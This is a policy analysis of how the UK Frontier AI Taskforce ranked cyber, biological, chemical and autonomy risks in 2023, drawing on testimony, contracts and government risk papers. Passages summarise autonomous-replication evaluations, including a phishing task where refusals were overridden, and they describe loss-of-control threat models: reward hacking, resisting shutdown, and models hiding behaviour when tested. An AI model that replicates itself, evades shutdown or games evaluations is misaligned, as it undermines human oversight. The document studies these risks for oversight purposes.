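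Hogarth's reasons would also have applied to chemical weapons, since a chemical attack can kill many people and the British state has long had experts on the subject. Ben Brooks of Stability AI came closer to chemistry than Hogarth did. He expected the taskforce to look at new abilities that emerge in the largest models, such as whether a model could help to synthesise "a dangerous biological molecule or compound". The AI Safety Institute later treated chemical and biological capabilities as a single workstream, alongside one on cyber, and justified both workstreams by the large-scale harm that could follow "if left unchecked". This extended Hogarth's argument about severity to chemistry, but only after the taskforce had become the institute, so it isn't evidence that anyone reasoned this way about chemistry in the summer of 2023.

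The omission of autonomy is stranger, because Hogarth raised points that could have led to it. He told the peers about Toolformer, a research project in which a language model learned to operate other software tools, but he used it only to show that language models can do more than language. He also said that the computing power that goes into new models might grow as much as a millionfold within a decade, with "pretty breathtaking" results. He could have argued from these points that models would soon be acting for themselves and that someone should test for it, but he didn't.

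### From "God-like AI" to augmented threats

In April 2023, five months before the hearing, Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times that focused almost entirely on autonomy. Today in the Markets reproduces it in full as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that "learns and develops autonomously" and can transform the world around it. He feared that a few companies were racing to build one without knowing how to control it, and that it could make humanity obsolete or destroy it.

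Hogarth was particularly worried about how few people worked on alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems goals that match human values. In 2021 he and a co-author had counted fewer than 100 such researchers across the main AI companies. They made up 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and about 7 per cent of OpenAI's. He wanted governments to restrict attempts to build God-like AI to a highly secure facility, which he called "The Island", and to make all other attempts illegal.

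Hogarth mentioned weapons only briefly in the essay. He noted that current models could tell you how to engineer a biochemical weapon, and that an AI with superhuman programming skill could be used to develop cyber weapons. He gave nearly the same programming example at the hearing, so the worry predated his new job, but by then it had moved to the top of the list.

Hogarth's essay described two paths to disaster, one that was already harming particular groups of people and one that could rapidly affect all life on Earth. His examples of present harm were deepfakes, scams and a man's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. He wanted people to tackle both paths "concurrently and urgently". Yet the taskforce started with misuse for cyber and biological attacks, which falls somewhere between the two, and by September he was talking about the order of work. Perhaps running a team of 10 had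 taught him that one office couldn't do everything he thought the world should do. He may also have thought misuse was the part of the problem a government could start measuring straight away. He didn't explain the change to the Lords, and nobody asked him about the essay.

Hogarth's public remarks over the summer help to date the order of work. When he was appointed in June, he told researchers on Twitter that he had "£100m to spend on AI safety" and the first global conference to prepare for, according to *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He doesn't single out any particular danger in the passages quoted there.

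In an interview the BBC broadcast on 17 July, Hogarth said "we've got to think about how to protect British jobs" (AIB, *BBC News launches week-long focus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The BBC's written report, reprinted in The Financial Gazette as *‘Inevitable’ jobs will be more automated, says new AI adviser*, gives two examples of the harms that concerned him: a wrongful arrest if police relied on AI, and malicious code that led to more cybercrime. Cyber was therefore already among his concerns, alongside a societal harm, but neither example involved biology. He also said people shouldn't dismiss warnings of an existential threat, and wouldn't say how he planned to spend the money.

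The order had changed by the time Hogarth spoke to TIME for its profile *Ian Hogarth* (2023), which the magazine updated on 7 September. The profile places the interview two months after Sunak's June announcement, so in about August. Hogarth said that the taskforce would put near-term risks first, despite his essay. He began with cyberattacks, because so much money was going into better coding tools, which would also help attackers, and then named biosecurity as another focus. If the July interview reflected his real thinking, he settled on these two priorities in the few weeks between the two interviews. But he might already have had the plan in July and kept quiet about it.

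He put the choice most clearly in the Financial Times interview in September, when, according to Electronic Specifier, he said that his team was giving most of its attention to "augmented national security risks". These are existing risks that AI makes worse. Governments were defending hospitals against hackers and watching for biological attacks long before ChatGPT, whereas the God-like AI of his essay would be a new kind of danger.

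Later accounts from the institute add little to this. In *Our First Year* (2024), Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that it focused on "the gravest of risks which are the sober responsibility of governments". That would justify working on loss of control as much as on security. When TIME quoted Hogarth in January 2025, he talked about AI safety as a global public good and didn't revisit why cyber and biology had come first.

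## What the taskforce's partnerships show about its choices

The taskforce's contracts and partnerships are evidence of how it acted on the priorities Hogarth explained in his testimony, and one contract is older than any public statement of those priorities. On 24 July 2023, five weeks after the government named Hogarth as chair, DSIT hired the American cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits to develop tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's public register of contracts. In an interview the BBC broadcast a week earlier, Hogarth wouldn't say how he planned to spend the taskforce's money. He had probably settled on cyber by then and was keeping quiet about it.

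By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partners. It announced six in its first progress report and two in its second. It announced the other three, Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific, between the two reports. *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce* (Carruthers, 2023), a notice on Advai's website, is dated 18 October and links to the government's announcement of all three.

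| Partner | Announced (2023) | Risk or job covered |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | 7 September | Autonomy, and "risks just beyond the frontier" |
| Redwood Research | 7 September | None named; same agenda as ARC Evals |
| RAND | 7 September | None named; same agenda as ARC Evals, though its own study was on biological attacks |
| Trail of Bits | 7 September | Cyberattacks |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 7 September | Societal harms |
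| Center for AI Safety | 7 September | None named; links with other scientists |
| Advai | By 18 October | Weaknesses in AI systems |
| Faculty | By 18 October | Misuse by novices |
| Gryphon Scientific | By 18 October | Biology |
| Apollo Research | 30 October | Loss of control, including deception by models |
| OpenMined | 30 October | None; technical infrastructure for research |

Counting the rows is a poor way to rank the risks, because several partners had no named risk and none of the first six had biology as its stated job, although Hogarth put biology at the top five days later. The government's web page for the second progress report was closer to his order. It described the 11 partners as working "across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour" and left out societal harms.

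### What the contracts add

Contract notices from 2023 show roughly how much four of the partners' contracts were worth. Trail of Bits won two more contracts in September, the larger worth £406,100 according to Contracts Finder, bringing the total for its three contracts to £658,800. Faculty, a British AI company, got £487,325, and Advai got £122,870. Contracts Finder lists £52,776 for Gryphon, a consultancy in the physical and life sciences.

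Trail of Bits got more than 12 times as much as Gryphon, but the contract figures are a poor guide to how high a priority biology was. The four firms' contracts add up to about £1.3 million of a £100 million budget, and some work on biology may have gone through other partners. The technology news site CFOtech UK described Faculty's job as gauging how far language models could improve the abilities of "a novice bad actor", which could include a novice with an interest in pathogens.

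Partner lists and contract notices also leave out staff time and classified work, so they would not show a government biologist questioning a chatbot about secret material. Hogarth had told the peers that the state already employed people who defended the country against biological attacks, so the taskforce may have needed fewer outside biologists than outside hackers. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence as well as the idea that biology was a low priority does.

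The partners' work and funding changed in early 2024, after the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. Gryphon's contract for January to April was worth £392,487, more than seven times its first, according to Contracts Finder (2024). Faculty's new contract, worth just over £1 million, covered biological data, personalised phishing emails and methods of getting past safeguards. Trail of Bits moved from cyber capabilities to testing safeguards, under a contract worth £255,600.

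In its *Framework Award Form*, DSIT described the September cyber work in Hogarth's terms, as an impact assessment of the spread of AI cyber capabilities "on National Security". Both sides signed the form two days after Hogarth spoke to the Lords, but it lists the work as "Phase 1B, Month 2-3", so the work looks like the continuation of an existing project. Cyber is therefore the one priority with good evidence of paid work well before Hogarth defended it in public.

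### The autonomy tests that already existed

Hogarth did not explain in his testimony why AI autonomy ranked just below cyber and biology. The most likely explanation is the taskforce's partnership with ARC Evals, an American non-profit, now called METR, that had been testing models for autonomy before the taskforce existed. In September, the taskforce cited this work as ARC Evals' credential, noting that it had assessed systems for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

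ARC Evals set out its method in a 2023 report. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wanted to measure "autonomous replication and adaptation". By this they meant that a system could do four things without help:

- make money
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install itself on new computers and improve itself
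- notice when a plan was failing and try another

The researchers wanted the definition to cover models that someone had leaked or stolen. Those models have already left their developer, so the definition doesn't require a system to escape.

A language model only produces text, so the team first had to turn models into agents. They wrote programs, known as scaffolding, that give the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes its next action, and the program carries it out on a virtual computer and adds the result to the model's next prompt. This repeats until the agent gives an answer or gets stuck. The team built four agents, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. One of the GPT-4 agents used a version that OpenAI had shared with outside testers before release.

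Each agent tried 12 tasks. The easiest was to search a computer's files for a password. Harder ones included setting up an open-source language model on a rented server and carrying out a phishing attack, from researching the target to building a fake website. The target was a real student who had agreed to take part, but supervisors intercepted the agent's emails and acted as the student. They also overrode the models' refusals, because they wanted to find out what the agents were able to do.

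The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and got through many individual steps, but they didn't recover when something went wrong. In one phishing attempt, an agent took more than a hundred actions and based its email on research about a different person with the same name as its target.

The tasks were deliberately easier than surviving in the real world. An agent that could replicate itself should complete most or all of them, so one that fails most of them is probably far from being able to replicate. But the result applied only to the four agents tested. Kinniment and colleagues warned that further training or better scaffolding could produce much more capable agents from the same models, and that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

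Some copies of the report are dated as late as December 2023, but the work was public earlier. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, an October 2023 survey of testing methods, described the report's four agents and 12 tasks. The taskforce was using the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" by 7 September.

The taskforce was a new government team with about 10 experts, so it had a lot to gain from working with ARC Evals, which already had a definition of the danger, a set of tasks and experience of testing an unreleased model. ARC Evals hadn't published its agents' code, so reading its report was no substitute for working with it directly.

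Testing for autonomy also overlapped with testing for cyber capabilities. Phishing was one of the 12 tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues listed ransomware among the harms that large numbers of self-copying agents could cause. Much of what a team builds to test whether an agent can break into a computer can also be used to test whether it can act alone. The institute later bought work on both under one contract, recorded in Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

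Apollo Research joined the list much later and studied a different part of the problem, deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The Frontier AI Taskforce said on 30 October that it "had been working" with Apollo on loss of control, but did not say when that work began.

### RAND's study of biological attacks

For biology, the most relevant research among the partners was at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The taskforce said it would work with RAND's Christopher Mouton, who was leading a study of whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested this uplift directly by comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet.

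The researchers wrote four scenarios with different kinds of attacker, such as a doomsday cult. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours. Nobody used classified information or did laboratory work.

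Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the 12 plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave first scores separately, met for two days to argue about them, and scored again. Mouton and colleagues combined each plan's biological score, *B*, and operational score, *O*, into a single measure of viability:

*V* = √(*B* × *O*)

This formula lowers the score of a plan that is strong on one side and weak on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37, compared with about 2.9 for an ordinary average. The choice makes sense because excellent logistics don't make up for a useless pathogen.

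Plans by teams with a language model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans by teams with only the internet. The 0.22-point difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64).

| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | – | – |
| With LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| With LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |

No plan was sound enough for an attacker to act on. LLM A often refused to answer, so its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers.

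The researchers also ran three extra teams, whose results are a reason to be careful with the main result. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15, even though they had a model. A team skilled at getting past models' safeguards had the highest, at 5.24, but the researchers found that it had done well mainly by reading published research carefully. Its score may also be too high, because only four experts marked it and they skipped the meeting that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

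The study compared only four plans with eight, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues said they would want more teams and models in future, and they didn't measure how far the models were from being useful. In March 2024 Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should treat the findings as conclusive. That seems right. The study is decent evidence that the models of summer 2023 weren't a great help to planners, but it is poor evidence about anything later or about laboratory work.

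None of this could have led the taskforce to put biology first. Mouton and colleagues (2023) published an interim report on 16 October, which found that models could produce worrying text but left its practical effect to future research. RAND's newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) announced the final result in January 2024. Hogarth had named biology as a priority more than a month before the interim report. RAND's researchers may have shared early impressions in private, but these would have been reassuring if they matched the final result.

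The taskforce could still reasonably have wanted to test biology. A null result in 2023 gives it a baseline for the next model. The worry was that AI might supply the knowledge whose absence had made earlier biological attacks fail, so the case for testing did not depend on such attacks being common. Mouton and colleagues noted that only 36 of more than 200,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years had involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero.

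### Who sat on the advisory board

The taskforce announced its advisory board on the same day as its first six partners. It explained the board's make-up by saying that several frontier risks "touch areas of national security". Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported that the taskforce would focus particularly on systems that posed significant risks to public safety and global security. The article quoted no explanation of the board's make-up that mentioned jobs or bias.

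The three security officials gave Hogarth's team access to the parts of government with the relevant expertise. The link is obvious for cyber, because Anne Keast-Butler ran GCHQ and the taskforce's description of her mentioned cyber-criminals and hostile foreign powers. Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, had worked on national security, online harms and crime reduction. Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security, was a former technology investor.

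Nobody on the board specialised in biological weapons. Collins and van Someren had jobs broad enough to cover the subject and could presumably find the government's experts, but the board had a stronger link to cyber because the head of GCHQ was a member. The board's membership therefore explains the emphasis on national security in general, and on cyber in particular, better than it explains the emphasis on biology.

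The board's membership also helps explain the focus on autonomy. Paul Christiano, one of the two AI researchers on the board, had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, from which ARC Evals took its name, and had co-written the report on autonomous replication, which set out the leading test of autonomy. Some of the taskforce's own researchers had worked at Redwood Research or the Center for AI Safety, both of which became partners. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they mean the partners were not an independent check on the taskforce's view of the risks.

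The board probably didn't make the original choice, because Trail of Bits was working on cyber more than six weeks before the taskforce announced any board members. Some of those members may already have been advising Hogarth informally, though.

### Did the taskforce choose what it could measure?

The taskforce had a few months and a handful of researchers, so it may have picked the risks for which somebody already had a test. The wording of some contracts fits this explanation. DSIT gave Faculty its contract without competition, and Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) records the reason that only Faculty could supply the services. In Contracts Finder, DSIT likewise described Advai's work as research on "a unique capability Advai have", which implies that the capability already existed. But a department in a hurry also needs a legal reason to skip a competition, so the wording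 may reflect that need instead.

The order of priorities is harder to reconcile with the theory that the taskforce favoured risks it could measure quickly. Autonomy had the most complete set of tests of the three risks, yet it ranked below cyber and biology. Trail of Bits was being paid to *develop* cyber tests. In biology, Mouton and colleagues wrote that the field had no established methods for evaluating the risk, and their own experiment took seven weeks before scoring began. The taskforce announced its partnership with RAND eight weeks before the summit.

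Even the tests for autonomy were not fully ready. *Evaluating Large Language Models* described the testing of AI agents as "in its infancy". In another set of agent tests it discussed, which used realistic copies of websites, the best agent built on GPT-4 completed only about 11 per cent of the tasks.

Societal harms are a bigger problem for the theory. Researchers had been publishing tests for biased and toxic output since well before ChatGPT, so bias should have been near the top if ease of measurement had decided the ranking, but the taskforce ranked societal harms lower. It did so even though it thought it could test for them and worked on social testing from the start. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who founded the Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment to help it develop "a range of social evaluations". Rumman Chowdhury, who had helped lead the large public red-teaming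 event in Las Vegas that August, arrived in October to work on societal impacts.

Once Hogarth had decided to start with national security, the available partners shaped the work and probably led the taskforce to include autonomy. They also tended to be organisations the government already knew, which may have mattered as much as whether they had a test. Faculty had worked for the government for nearly a decade, including on detecting Islamic State propaganda, and Advai had grown out of Ministry of Defence contracts.

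Neither version accounts for chemical weapons, which ranked alongside autonomy. The taskforce didn't name them in describing any of its 11 partners.

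## The government's October 2023 papers on frontier AI risk

The UK government published its papers on AI risk on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. They cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They were probably not the analysis behind the taskforce's priorities, because they came out six weeks after Hogarth told the Lords which risks he had put first. They also express more doubt about some of those risks than the taskforce's priorities would suggest.

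### Who wrote the papers

*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper and the main document, is a review of published research with 279 footnotes and no named author. Officials wrote it to explain why AI risk needed more research. They said some experts thought the risks overstated and that they had focused on evidence for risks, so the paper is not a neutral estimate of the danger. They called a loss of trust in AI the "overarching risk", because it would deny people the technology's benefits. Donelan had used "safety" in a similar sense when she launched the taskforce in April.

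Eight outside experts commented on the paper. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, also sat on the taskforce's advisory board. The others were Alexander Babuta, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman, and not all of them shared Bengio's and Christiano's worries. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is a well-known critic of AI hype, and Solaiman had worked on how to evaluate the social impact of generative AI. According to the disclaimer at the front, the paper represented neither the panel's views nor government policy, so it isn't evidence of what the experts endorsed or what the government had decided to test.

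Three annexes go with it. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the prime minister and cabinet, prepared *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). It thanked more than 50 experts for their help, "often with unreasonable deadlines". They included Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, and seven people from Google DeepMind. Alex van Someren, another member of the taskforce's board, and officials from GCHQ also helped. None of the people GO-Science thanked by name had a job title in biosecurity.

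The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is a short assessment by unnamed officials, who used intelligence assessments among their sources and left out military risks. Annex C, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), has a cover date of January 2024, and officials added it to the web page for the papers, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), only in April 2025. The full report therefore can't have influenced anyone in 2023, although GO-Science had included short versions of its scenarios in Annex A.

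| Paper | Prepared by | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | Unnamed officials, with comments from eight experts | Published research | October 2023 |
| Future risks (Annex A) | GO-Science | Experts and desk research, April–September 2023 | October 2023 |
| Risks to 2025 (Annex B) | Unnamed officials | Intelligence assessments, research, expert advice and open sources | October 2023 |
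| 2030 scenarios (Annex C) | GO-Science | Experts, workshops and a small public consultation | January 2024 |

### Biology and chemistry

In the discussion paper, officials put biological and chemical weapons under a single heading, "Dual Use Science risks", which probably helps explain why chemical weapons joined the taskforce's list. Officials worried about models that could explain how to obtain materials or work out why an experiment failed, and these abilities could help a chemist as much as a biologist. Some of the most concrete evidence came from chemistry, where researchers had built AI agents that supported the synthesis of chemicals by searching the web and writing code to run laboratory robots.

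Officials also worried about chatbots being combined with biological design tools, which are narrower AI systems that help scientists design proteins and other biological agents. These tools could already generate new proteins with simple functions. A chatbot could operate one for someone without the training to use it. Developers often release these tools as open source, which makes it hard to add safeguards.

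But officials acknowledged that the evidence was limited. They wrote that experts disagreed about how large the danger was, that the impact of current systems on biological and chemical security was "still limited", and that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work. They also wrote that it was unclear whether a model added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did "not yet control for this". RAND did not publish its comparison of models with web search until January 2024.

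The sourcing is thin as well. Six of the footnotes on this subject cite the same report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. That report hadn't been published yet, so readers in October 2023 couldn't have checked much of the case. Officials also wrote that "studies" had shown models giving instructions on how to acquire dangerous materials, but cited only one study.

This evidence only weakly supports the claim that AI had made biological attacks easier, but it is a decent reason to test whether it had. A government can learn something new from a test when experts disagree and nobody has run a controlled comparison. Hogarth could have made a stronger case to the Lords with this argument than with his appeal to unnamed briefings. He would still have needed his point about how bad an attack could be to justify choosing biology, since many other harms were also uncertain.

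### Cyberattacks and the forecasts to 2025

The evidence on cyberattacks was firmer because criminals were already using AI. Officials reported that criminals were using it to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted and to write persuasive phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Users of underground forums claimed that ChatGPT helped them recreate malware in different programming languages. AI had also helped create viruses that changed over time to avoid detection, which would once have taken experts a lot of work.

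The UK government described the uplift from current models as limited because the models often made things up or gave unhelpful answers, but it expected the uplift to grow as models improved. It didn't know whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end. It thought defenders might fall behind in the short term, since using AI to find and repair flaws might require much more capable models than existed at the time.

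To show that AI could create new kinds of attack, one of the papers described malware that behaves harmlessly until it detects its intended victim. The source was a 2018 conference talk, given four years before ChatGPT was released, so the example is not evidence about frontier AI.

The assessment to 2025 ranks the risks more clearly than any of the other papers. Officials judged that digital risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, were the most likely to occur and would have the highest impact by 2025. They used standard phrases for many of their forecasts and published a "probability yardstick" that gives each phrase a numerical range.

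| Forecast to 2025 | Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI lowers the barriers for less sophisticated attackers | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| The need for physical supplies still hinders sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Criminals' use of AI makes scams, ransomware and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Physical security risks rise as AI enters more physical systems | Likely | 55–75% |
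| AI speeds up some related technologies, such as biotechnology | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |

Some of the words sound less alarming than the probabilities they stand for. On this scale, "unlikely" meant that officials gave AI at least a one-in-four chance of fully automating hacking by 2025. AISI's later tests help to judge that forecast.

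Officials also thought AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. Hogarth had made the same point in September, when he talked about "augmented national security risks".

The assessment is much less useful for explaining why biology was a joint top priority with cyber. Instructions for making weapons come last in its list of six significant risks, though the list may not be in order of importance. Officials also didn't estimate the probability of AI helping someone to build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. They wrote that an attacker would still have to acquire components and equipment, and would need tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing a job. They added that these barriers had been falling and that AI could speed this up.

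The short time horizon partly explains this caution. The UK government expected that any added risk from AI's effect on biotechnology would probably be felt after 2025. A team building tests for several generations of models had good reason to look beyond 2025.

### Two ways to lose control

In the discussion paper, officials described two ways people could lose control of AI. People might gradually hand control to AI systems, or the systems might take it.

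People could hand control to AI systems even if no system acted against human instructions. A company might let software make more of its decisions because it is cheaper or better than staff. Its competitors would then face pressure to do the same. People also tend to trust automated advice too much. Once an economy depends on such systems, taking back control becomes expensive, and AI might change society in ways that no developer intended. Officials compared this to climate change, which is difficult to stop even though many people can see it happening.

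The government's papers argued that harmful systems were already in use, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. These examples are good evidence that organisations rely on faulty software, but they do little to show that organisations can't stop using it, since a hospital can switch off a bad program.

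To take control, an AI system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the capabilities to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person, such as a terrorist who gives a system the goal of preserving itself, or from a goal that the developers never intended. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train an AI system to grasp a ball. The system instead learned to place its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to have grasped the ball. This behaviour is harmless in a laboratory, but reducing human control would help a system achieve many possible goals. For example, a system with the goal of keeping a service running might resist being shut down because that would stop the service.

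Officials picked out three capabilities that would matter:

- *Manipulation.* In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one opinion. In a later survey, they agreed with that opinion considerably more often.
- *Cyber offence.* A system that could break into computers might gain money, computing power or access to critical infrastructure.
- *Autonomous replication and adaptation.* No current system could do this, but officials cited ARC Evals' finding that AI agents could complete some relevant tasks.

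This account helps make sense of the taskforce's work on autonomy. A system with hostile goals but no ability to act on them poses little danger, so testers can learn something useful by studying capabilities alone, as ARC Evals did. Apollo Research's work on deception came closer to studying disposition. Testers can't learn much from either approach about a gradual handover, which depends on how companies and their customers behave.

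It also suggests a reason for putting cyber first that Hogarth didn't give the Lords. Cyber offence is useful to criminals, and it is also one of the three capabilities a system would need to escape human control. A government can therefore learn about both risks from a good cyber test, but not from a test of whether a chatbot can help a novice in a biology laboratory.

Officials didn't claim that any of this was likely. They called catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and wrote that many experts thought the likelihood very low. GO-Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems, but said that many experts saw few plausible routes to one. To pose such a threat, a system would need to gain control over something like weapons or financial systems and then make people's countermeasures ineffective. Saying that a risk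 can't be ruled out is a very weak claim, and isn't enough reason on its own to put that risk on a testing list.

GO-Science's experts broadly agreed on which characteristics were riskiest, including self-improvement, the ability to evade a shutdown, and the ability to notice a test and behave differently during it. But there were no agreed ways to measure these characteristics. A team of AI researchers could work on developing them, regardless of who was right about the risk of extinction.

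GO-Science was also unusually blunt about the AI industry's incentives. Its experts' estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. It noted that many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it, and that a reputation for powerful models helped companies attract investment. It thought these incentives were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. Hogarth had told the Lords that his concerns came partly from people inside the frontier community. Although GO-Science wasn't writing about warnings of biological attacks or cyberattacks, its point is a reason for some caution about those too, because a company can make its model seem powerful by warning that it is dangerous.

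### The evidence for risks the taskforce ranked lower

The UK government's discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) devotes about three pages each to societal harms, misuse and loss of control in its PDF version, starting with societal harms. Biology and chemistry together get about one page, roughly as much as bias or disruption to jobs.

Officials were also more certain about some of these harms than about anything they wrote on biology. They stated as a finding that frontier AI systems reproduced and perpetuated the biases in their training data. Deleting race and gender from the data generally didn't help, because models could infer them from names and locations. These biases mattered most in hiring, lending and healthcare.

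The papers' forecasts for jobs were less certain. Studies suggested that IT, finance and law were the most exposed to disruption, but new kinds of work might roughly replace the jobs lost to automation, as they had before 1980.

On disinformation, officials cited an experiment in which people could tell text by GPT-3, a 2020 model, from human writing only about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. They expected AI to make propaganda cheaper and more personal. But they noted that propaganda written by people was already cheap, which weakens the argument that making it cheaper would change much. Their point about personalisation is stronger, since paying people to write a different message for every voter would be expensive.

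The assessment to 2025 ranked disinformation higher than the taskforce did. It forecast that risks to political systems and societies would become as significant as digital risks by 2025. GO-Science warned that it would be "inefficient" to focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones. It added that work on today's harms would probably be good preparation for some future ones.

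The taskforce's order of priorities doesn't follow from the papers. Ranking the risks by strength of evidence would have put bias ahead of biology, and following the assessment of risks to 2025 would have put cyber first, with disinformation close behind. Putting biology first requires another reason, such as the scale of the worst case or the government's existing expertise in defending against biological attacks. Hogarth relied on both in his testimony, and neither depends on the papers.

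### Five versions of 2030

GO-Science's scenarios describe how AI might develop by 2030. Its staff started with five uncertainties about AI and worked out, with help from more than 30 experts, which combinations were plausible. They left out any new government policy so that officials could test their own ideas against each scenario. They also deliberately left out any future that was largely benign, and GO-Science said the scenarios "are not predictions".

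In the full report, GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five uncertainties. The scores for three of them show different ways things could go wrong.

| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Global cooperation | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 1 | Open-source agents cause accidents and serve attackers |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | Automation raises unemployment and poverty |
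| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 2 | Fraud, fakes and other misuse overwhelm the authorities |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 2 | Nobody can test a very general system properly |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 3 | Progress stalls and investors lose interest |

In the scenario called "Unpredictable Advanced AI", terrorists try to develop biological weapons only in 2030, after a breakthrough in open-source systems. Cyberattacks have become much more frequent and severe by then. This order fits the assessment of risks to 2025, in which cyber was the nearer danger.

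GO-Science gave its best safety score to the scenario with mass unemployment. It used "safety" to mean that systems mostly behave as their operators expect. The systems in this scenario do, but they still put people out of work. A model could pass every test for misuse and autonomy and still cause that kind of harm, which limits what a testing team can offer.

In the October 2023 version of Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, evaluators can't tell whether a system is behaving well or has recognised that it is being tested and is hiding something.

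GO-Science also had a research company, Thinks, discuss the scenarios with members of the public. Participants cared more about safety than about how capable AI became, and they held government and regulators responsible for ensuring safety. They found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits, which isn't surprising given that all five scenarios described troubled futures.

### How the press reported the papers

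Some of the confusion in the coverage came from the UK Government's press release, which presented the three October papers as a single "report" that drew on "UK intelligence assessments". The release's list of the three parts made clear that the reference to intelligence applied to the assessment to 2025, but journalists in a hurry could easily miss that.

Several news reports confused the GO-Science paper with the government's assessment to 2025. The Journal (2023) told Irish readers that the GO-Science paper was based on sources including UK intelligence, although GO-Science described its method as expert engagement and desk research. The mistake is understandable because GCHQ officials did contribute. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) credited GO-Science with forecasts about terrorism and cybercrime that came from the assessment to 2025.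 These mistakes lent the authority of secret intelligence to GO-Science's remarks about extinction.

In a list of policy questions after its unemployment scenario, GO-Science asked only whether the tax system should respond to large gains from automation. The Independent reported that the government had suggested a "robot tax" might be necessary. Sunak quoted a statement about what governments should prioritise, not how likely extinction is, but the newspaper's headline said he had warned that the extinction risk was "on same scale" as pandemics or nuclear war.

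The headline of City AM's *No10* said Downing Street couldn't rule out an existential threat. That claim came from a paper marked "Not a statement of government policy". City AM reported straight afterwards that GO-Science thought the threat highly unlikely. But it also presented events from the scenarios as things researchers "warn" about, which makes a planning exercise sound like a forecast.

Gizmodo's *This AI Threat Summit Is a Doomer’s Paradise* mocked the discussion paper for its bioweapons and "a manipulative evil AI love interest". The love interest was presumably the companion chatbot in the paper's passage on manipulation. One user of that chatbot described themselves as "happily retired from human relationships". Officials had cited it as an early sign that a chatbot could win people's trust, without suggesting it was evil. The government's definition of "frontier AI" covered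 the best models of the day as well as future ones, though Gizmodo told readers that the term was the paper's name for future, more powerful systems.

The BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns* was the most careful of these accounts, though it too called frontier AI "powerful future AI systems". It led with cyberattacks and trust in online content, as the assessment to 2025 did, and quoted GO-Science's view that few plausible routes led to extinction. The BBC also interviewed Rachel Coldicutt, an expert on the social impact of technology. She thought the summit focused too much on future risks, and that this suited companies that wanted to avoid regulation of their current products. But she credited the papers with "moderating some of the fervour", and saw a gap between the political and technical positions.

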